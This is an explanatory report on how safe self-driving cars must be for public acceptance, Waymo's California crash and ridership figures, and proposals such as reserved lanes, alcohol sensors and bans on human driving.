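Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough*, ran three studies with a total of 4,566 people. In the first, they used answers from 1,745 Americans about how much safer than the average human driver a ride-hailing car would need to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record. They answered on a slider from 0 (the average accident rate) to 100 (no accidents).

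Only 11 per cent of survey respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than average. Shariff and his co-authors compared this with a RAND Corporation estimate that introducing the cars at that level of safety, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 per cent. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car, which is reasonable if they believe their ratings.

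Some of that confidence may be justified, because a few bad drivers can make most others safer than average. If one driver in ten caused half of all crashes, the other nine would each cause 44 per cent fewer than average. But 66 per cent is still high for a typical driver, and the slider didn't let people rate themselves worse than average. The second study did, by asking people to rank themselves and the car against other drivers. Again, people who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car. The third study tried to correct people's inflated view of themselves, and Shariff and colleagues concluded that such biases are hard to correct.

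People held machines to a higher standard than human drivers, but not at every level of safety. At 10 per cent safer than average, they were no more willing to ride with a human than with a machine, but at 75 and 90 per cent safer, they were significantly more willing to accept the human. People's high safety demands therefore come partly from distrust of machines and partly from their high opinion of themselves.

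Answers given on a hypothetical slider are weak evidence of whether people will ride in a robotaxi, because few passengers know the vehicle's crash rate, let alone compare it with a personal threshold. The answers are a better guide to how people might react to published safety figures.

### Crashes that count against a blameless car

These demands could make human unpredictability a barrier even to a car that drives perfectly. By the rough estimate from IIHS's figures, a car that never caused a crash would have only 55 per cent fewer crashes. Anyone who wanted a 75 per cent reduction would reject it unless it also avoided many of the crashes that other people cause.

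Waymo's cars do avoid some of those. Their 68 per cent reduction in police-reportable crashes falls short of the 75 per cent mark, though the 82 per cent reduction that Waymo reports for injury crashes exceeds it. The typical respondent in Shariff's study thought their own driving would achieve a reduction almost as large as 68 per cent, which may help explain why good safety figures persuade so few people. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 72 per cent said they would be safer riding in a car they drove themselves, and 8 per cent chose the driverless car.

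People also hear about individual crashes far more often than crash rates, and the number of crashes grows with the fleet. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026. At the rate in the IIHS study, other people would have caused about 36 police-reportable crashes involving its cars in those three months. At five times the mileage, there would be about 180, or two a day, even if the cars drove just as safely. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) lists overreaction to accidents as one of three obstacles to adoption.

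State safety officials share that concern. In GHSA's July statement, *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), chief executive Jonathan Adkins said that for years "we have expected autonomous vehicles (AVs) to be flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He wanted officials to judge the cars on data from millions of miles and warned against overreacting to a single viral video.

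Some people in Shariff's study accepted much less than perfection, so saying that the public demands flawless driverless cars is an overstatement. Opinion in San Francisco is harder to reconcile with that claim, because it improved while the cars were having well-publicised failures. Unfair blame is a plausible risk for driverless cars, especially in cities where people know them only from the news, but there is little sign that it has stopped a service that was otherwise working.

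### What limits the number of rides

Ridership has not yet reached the limit set by public reluctance. In Pew's survey, 23 per cent of adults were at least somewhat comfortable with riding in an autonomous vehicle, but only 5 per cent had done so. Most people who are comfortable with riding have not yet had a ride, often because no service operates near them.

California publishes the best figures on actual use. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, which was a record and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo had over 2,100 cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, so each car averaged at most about 24 rides a day.

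The quarter as a whole was weaker, which might suggest that demand was running out:

| California | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Average trip with a passenger | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |
| Total miles driven | 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no passenger | 41.1% | 47.9% |

A shortage of cars was probably not the main limit on rides, because Waymo added cars and drove 18 per cent more miles but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing new areas, or that the cars may have been badly spread out while freeway service was returning. Trips were also longer, so passengers travelled about 5 per cent further in total than in the previous quarter, calculated by multiplying rides by average distance.

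Limited coverage explains some of the weakness. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. Weekly rides averaged about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. Passengers would probably not have come back so quickly if they had become afraid to ride. In Los Angeles County, 5 per cent of residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year and 28 per cent had used Uber or Lyft, but LAist noted that Waymo serves a smaller area than its rivals. In September it covered a little over 310 of the county's more than 10,000 square kilometres, although much of the county is mountain or desert.

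There is less evidence on cost. Higher-income people ride more, which Batur and Pendyala consider consistent with current prices and with where the services operate. Remote assistance looks affordable at the present scale. Waymo's staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about 1,760 times a day. If each case took two minutes, that would be 59 hours of work a day, enough to keep two or three people busy at any given time, though a company needs far more staff on hand for hours when many cars need help at once.

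Permits affect deployment more directly. Hubbard reports that in mid-August California's regulator gave Waymo permission to operate in 18 counties. The new areas include Sacramento and San Diego, and Waymo said it would expand into them gradually. Mass Transit reported that regulators bar the company from carrying unaccompanied minors, despite growing demand.

Public opinion can limit the fleets through those permits even when the cars are full. People who dislike robotaxis still have to share the street with them, even if they never ride in one, so they may ask politicians to keep them out. In YouGov's May survey, 51 per cent of Americans opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town and 31 per cent supported it. In London, which has far less experience of the cars than San Francisco, 42 per cent opposed them and 29 per cent were in favour.

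## Proposals to change the roads or the human drivers

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and better software does little to stop another driver from hitting a stationary car from behind. Changing where or how people drive might prevent some of these collisions. Engineers, officials and philosophers have proposed reserved lanes, alcohol sensors, speed limiters, radios in every car and a ban on human driving.

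### Lanes reserved for automated vehicles

A reserved lane needs enough automated vehicles to fill it. Suppose a motorway carries 8,000 vehicles an hour in four lanes, or 2,000 per lane. If 5 per cent are automated, the reserved lane carries 400 vehicles and the other 7,600 must use the remaining three lanes, at over 2,500 each, which is more than an ordinary lane can take. Traffic is spread evenly across the four lanes when 25 per cent of vehicles are automated. With two lanes, the share required is 50 per cent.

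Traffic flow simulations give thresholds in the same range. The table draws on *Impact and Implementation of Reserved Lanes for Automated Driving* (2020) and on earlier studies reviewed in two papers, *Freeway network design with exclusive lanes for automated vehicles* (2019) and *Network-wide safety impacts of dedicated lanes for connected and autonomous vehicles* (Sha, Singh and colleagues, 2023).

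| Simulated road | Automated share at which one or more reserved lanes help traffic |
|---|---|
| City main road, light traffic | 10% and over |
| City main road, congested | Over 60% |
| Four-lane motorway | Over 30% |
| Two-lane motorway | Over 50% |
| Two-lane road with traffic lights | Over 50% |

Waymo's vehicles make up a far smaller share of traffic than these. Even a 20 per cent share on the example motorway would mean 1,600 automated vehicles an hour, over a third of Waymo's American fleet.

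Estimates of how many vehicles a full lane could carry depend heavily on the assumed following gap. *Freeway Lane Management Approach in Mixed Traffic Environment with Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) gives 12,000 vehicles an hour if automated cars follow aggressively and 8,000 if they keep more room. The higher figure means a car every 0.3 seconds. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) gives a more believable 3,400 when 90 per cent of vehicles are automated.

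Sha and colleagues also studied safety by simulating a motorway and a major A-road near Manchester, counting near-collisions and converting these into estimated crashes. The table compares estimated crashes per kilometre driven, with and without a reserved lane, for the same share of automated vehicles.

| Automated share | Lane on both roads | Motorway only | A-road, outermost lane | A-road, innermost lane |
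|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5% | +5% | +3% | −5% |
| 40% | +3% | +9% | −3% | −5% |
| 60% | −3% | +4% | −5% | −12% |
| 80% | +11% | +18% | −1% | −3% |

A reserved lane on the motorway alone made crashes more common at every share of automated vehicles. At low shares, human drivers crowded into the remaining lanes, and at high shares, the reserved lane itself filled up. According to the paper's abstract, reserved lanes cut near-collisions by 53 to 58 per cent, but that drop appeared in every scenario at 80 per cent automation, so it came mainly from the vehicles. Some of the drop also came from the counting rule, because the researchers counted any moment within 1.5 seconds of a collision for human-driven cars, but only those within half a second for the most advanced automated cars.

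These simulations have a deeper weakness as a test of whether driverless cars need to be kept apart from erratic people. Ivanchev, Braud and colleagues (2019), in *On the Need for Novel Tools and Models for Mixed Traffic Analysis*, point out that almost all standard models of human drivers are collision-free, so a simulated driver never looks down at a phone and hits the car in front. The results cover crowding and merging, but not the crashes a separate lane would prevent by keeping drunk or distracted drivers away. A painted line might not prevent many of those crashes anyway, because a drunk driver can drift across it.

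Fewer experiments have used real people. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 63 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator, with one of three reserved-lane layouts or no reserved lane. The layout had no detectable effect on how closely they followed other vehicles or how often they nearly hit one. The researchers had calculated that they needed 116 drivers, so they could have missed a small or moderate effect.

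As automated trucks rose from a fifth of the traffic to four-fifths, the share of following time that drivers spent dangerously close to the vehicle ahead, with a gap under 1.5 seconds, fell from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent. This happened because drivers were behind a truck more often and always left trucks more room, not because they had become more careful. Differences between individual drivers accounted for over half the variation in the main results, which suggests that restraining the worst drivers might achieve more than redrawing the lanes.

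### Michigan's pilot lane

Michigan has come closest to building such a lane in the United States. Cavnue installed cameras, radar and radios along three miles of Interstate 94 near Detroit, and put flexible posts beside the left lane. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the lane would be open to all drivers except those in semi-trucks, and would communicate with cars that have Level 2 driver assistance. The Michigan Department of Transportation's page *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Pilot* gives December 2025 as the pilot's planned end date.

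The pilot could not test separation because ordinary drivers could use the lane. In May 2025, Cavnue announced federal environmental approval for a 39-mile corridor from Ann Arbor to Detroit (Cavnue, 2025). The approval was not evidence that the lane improved safety. According to the project description, *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor*, the full lane would also be open to all cars at first, and the state might restrict it to automated cars once they became common.

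### Whether a half-and-half mix is the most dangerous

*The 50% Problem*, a May 2025 essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that traffic will be at its worst when about half of it is automated, because there will be too few human drivers to uphold human customs and too few machines to coordinate with one another. It recommends that cities hold the automated share below half, move quickly past the midpoint in chosen zones, or reserve lanes and districts for automated vehicles.

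The essay supports this with imagined scenes, but it can be checked with arithmetic. In an evenly mixed fleet, a quarter of encounters are between two human drivers, half are between a human and a machine, and a quarter are between two machines. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate is 0.32 times the human rate, and nearly all its encounters are with humans. If every encounter involving a driverless car carried 0.32 times the usual risk, the total would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.32, or 0.49, about half the crashes of an all-human fleet. The midpoint would be more dangerous only if a human and a machine were more likely to collide than two humans, and Waymo's record suggests the opposite. But that record comes from small fleets, and the essay gives equal weight to the risk from drivers of partly automated cars who have to take over suddenly.

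Simulations don't show a midpoint slump in traffic flow either. In *MIXSim* (2026), when humans drove all the cars, a junction took 20.42 minutes to clear after a busy period. It took no more than 3.58 minutes once at least half the cars were automated. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) reports that performance improved until about 60 per cent of cars were automated, after which the gains levelled off. Other papers are less encouraging about the early years. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) reports only small gains in capacity in mixed traffic, and *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) reports lower flow at low speeds as the share of automated cars rose. None of these studies covers drivers who cut in because they know a driverless car will brake.

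### Alcohol sensors in new cars

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress told NHTSA to require new cars to detect drunk or impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The sensors must work passively, without the driver doing anything. The final rule was due within three years, with a possible extension of up to three more.

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, explains why there is still no rule. NHTSA found no product on the market that detects alcohol both passively and accurately. The agency is still developing test equipment, including a device that imitates a drunk person's breath, and gave no date for a rule.

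False alarms are the hardest problem for sensors that stop drunk drivers. NHTSA warned that even 99.9 per cent accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors, but its own figures imply more. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so with sensors in every car, one error in a thousand trips would mean 227 million errors a year. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving episodes in 2020, so nearly two in three interventions would stop a sober driver. Reducing that share to one in ten would require sensors that wrongly stop a sober driver only about once in 16,000 trips.

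Politics has also slowed the rule, and opponents call the technology a "kill switch". In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing its funding, according to the Associated Press's *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?*. In June a House committee voted the other way, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) complained that the committee had replaced a requirement with the possibility of a study. Fix (2026) reported in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* that NHTSA had still issued no regulation by late October.

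MADD cites an IIHS estimate that the law would eventually save over 10,000 lives a year. Alcohol-related crashes killed 11,904 people in 2024, so saving that many would require sensors in nearly every car that rarely miss a drunk driver. Breath-test locks, which courts and states impose on convicted drunk drivers, already work, but on a much smaller scale. MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) implies about 285,000 blocked attempts a year, or roughly one for every 450 of those 127 million episodes.

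### Automatic braking, speed limiters and jaywalking laws

Automatic emergency braking in human-driven cars would help robotaxis more, because it brakes the car behind. IIHS has found that automatic braking with a forward-collision warning halves rear-end crashes. If other drivers caused about 76 of Waymo's 88 rear-end injury crashes, halving those would remove about a fifth of all its injury crashes. The real reduction would be smaller, because many newer cars already have the system.

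In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet its automatic emergency braking standard. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes NHTSA's explanation that the technology had progressed less than expected. A safety group found the delay odd because the government is also speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

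The European Union has gone further on speeding by requiring intelligent speed assistance in every new car sold there since July 2024. The system uses cameras or maps to work out the speed limit, and warns or slows a driver who exceeds it. The driver can override it with the accelerator or switch it off until the next start. In British road trials, Lai and Carsten (2012) found that a version drivers could override reduced excessive speeding. But drivers tended to override it where it was most needed, and the drivers who stood to benefit most overrode it most. The European rule also lets manufacturers fit a system that only gives a warning, so the rule may reduce speeding less than the trial system did.

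Jaywalking laws have moved away from what Andrew Ng wanted. California, Waymo's largest market, relaxed its rules while the company's fleet there was growing. Since 2023, police in the state have been able to stop a jaywalker only when there is an immediate danger of a collision. New York City legalised jaywalking in 2025. Stricter policing might discourage pranksters, but driverless cars don't seem to need it for ordinary jaywalkers, since Waymo's software avoided every pedestrian crash in the Chandler simulations.

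### Cars that broadcast their position

If every vehicle sent out its position, speed and heading by radio, a driverless car could detect a van approaching from behind a building. NHTSA proposed in 2017 to require such radios in new cars but withdrew the proposal in 2023. Even with a mandate, equipping half of all cars would have taken about eight years if owners replaced 6 per cent of them a year.

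Until then, most road users send no messages. If one vehicle in ten has a radio, a driverless car gets messages from a tenth of the vehicles it meets, and two human-driven cars can warn each other in only one meeting in a hundred. Pedestrians and cyclists send nothing. The planner therefore can't assume a side street is empty because no message comes from it. It has to plan as if the radios did not exist, and can use a message only as an extra warning.

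A vehicle's radio broadcast also reveals little about its driver's intent. When the vehicle is in plain view, an autonomous car's radar and lidar have already measured its speed. If the driver has left the indicator on by mistake, the broadcast includes the false signal. If the driver is reading a text, the vehicle may broadcast a steady speed until it crashes. Roadside sensors like Michigan's are more promising for hidden hazards because they can detect people and vehicles without radios, though each covers only its own stretch of road.

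### Banning human driving

In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard made the best-known philosophical case for banning human driving. They held that selling driverless cars is wrong while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. But once the cars pose less risk to third parties, they argued, a person who insists on driving exposes others to avoidable danger. Society already forbids drunk driving for much the same reason, so they concluded that human driving should then be illegal.

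Crash rates roughly support the comparison with drunkenness. A driver at the American alcohol limit is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one, and human drivers in the IIHS study, which covered urban streets, had about three times Waymo's crash rate.

The argument is weaker on whether drivers have an alternative. A drunk person can wait or take a taxi, but most drivers cannot switch to a driverless car, because no service covers their roads and Waymo has only a few thousand vehicles for the whole country. A ban today would take away people's transport rather than make it safer. The principle would also seem to forbid driving an old car whenever the owner could afford a new one, since newer cars crash less, and most people would not accept that.

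In *Automated cars meet human drivers* (2020), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made the milder proposal that human driving could become more like machine driving, with the help of speed limiters and alcohol locks. They argued that people and machines form expectations about each other in different ways, which causes trouble in mixed traffic, and that engineers should not simply make the machines drive more like people. On this view, people who keep driving when a safer option exists owe others extra precautions but need not stop driving.

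That is easier to defend than a ban because it reduces the danger without stranding anyone, and it would help even where there are no robotaxis. It is still hard to enact. Congress can't settle on a sensor that stops only drunk people from driving, so a law that stops everyone from driving is a long way off.

### Which change has to come first

The demand to remove human drivers first is circular if taken strictly. If driverless cars can spread only on roads without human drivers, and people will stop driving only once driverless cars are everywhere, neither change can begin. The Conversation made the related point that a future with no traffic lights and with car parks turned into parks works only if every vehicle is automated. Michigan's plan has the same difficulty, because its lane becomes exclusive to automated cars only after they are common.

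Waymo's taxis have already spread among ordinary drivers without reserved lanes, a ban on human driving, or working alcohol sensors in other people's cars. This was possible partly because the company limits its operational design domain to avoid difficult places, a mild form of separation that doesn't require anyone else to leave the road. American regulators aren't waiting for separation either. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to let highly automated cars omit the brake pedal, and Techdirt reported in September 2026 that Zoox had won a federal exemption for its robotaxis.

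Some of the larger benefits still depend on automated vehicles already being common. Lanes carrying 3,400 cars an hour would require a higher share of automated vehicles than any city has. Some gains may come sooner. *How self-driving cars and human-driven cars could share the road* (Joe-Wong, 2023) reports simulations in which traffic improved once 20 to 50 per cent of vehicles were automated and chose routes for everyone's benefit. Junctions without traffic lights would need nearly every vehicle to be automated, and pedestrians and cyclists would still have to cross them.
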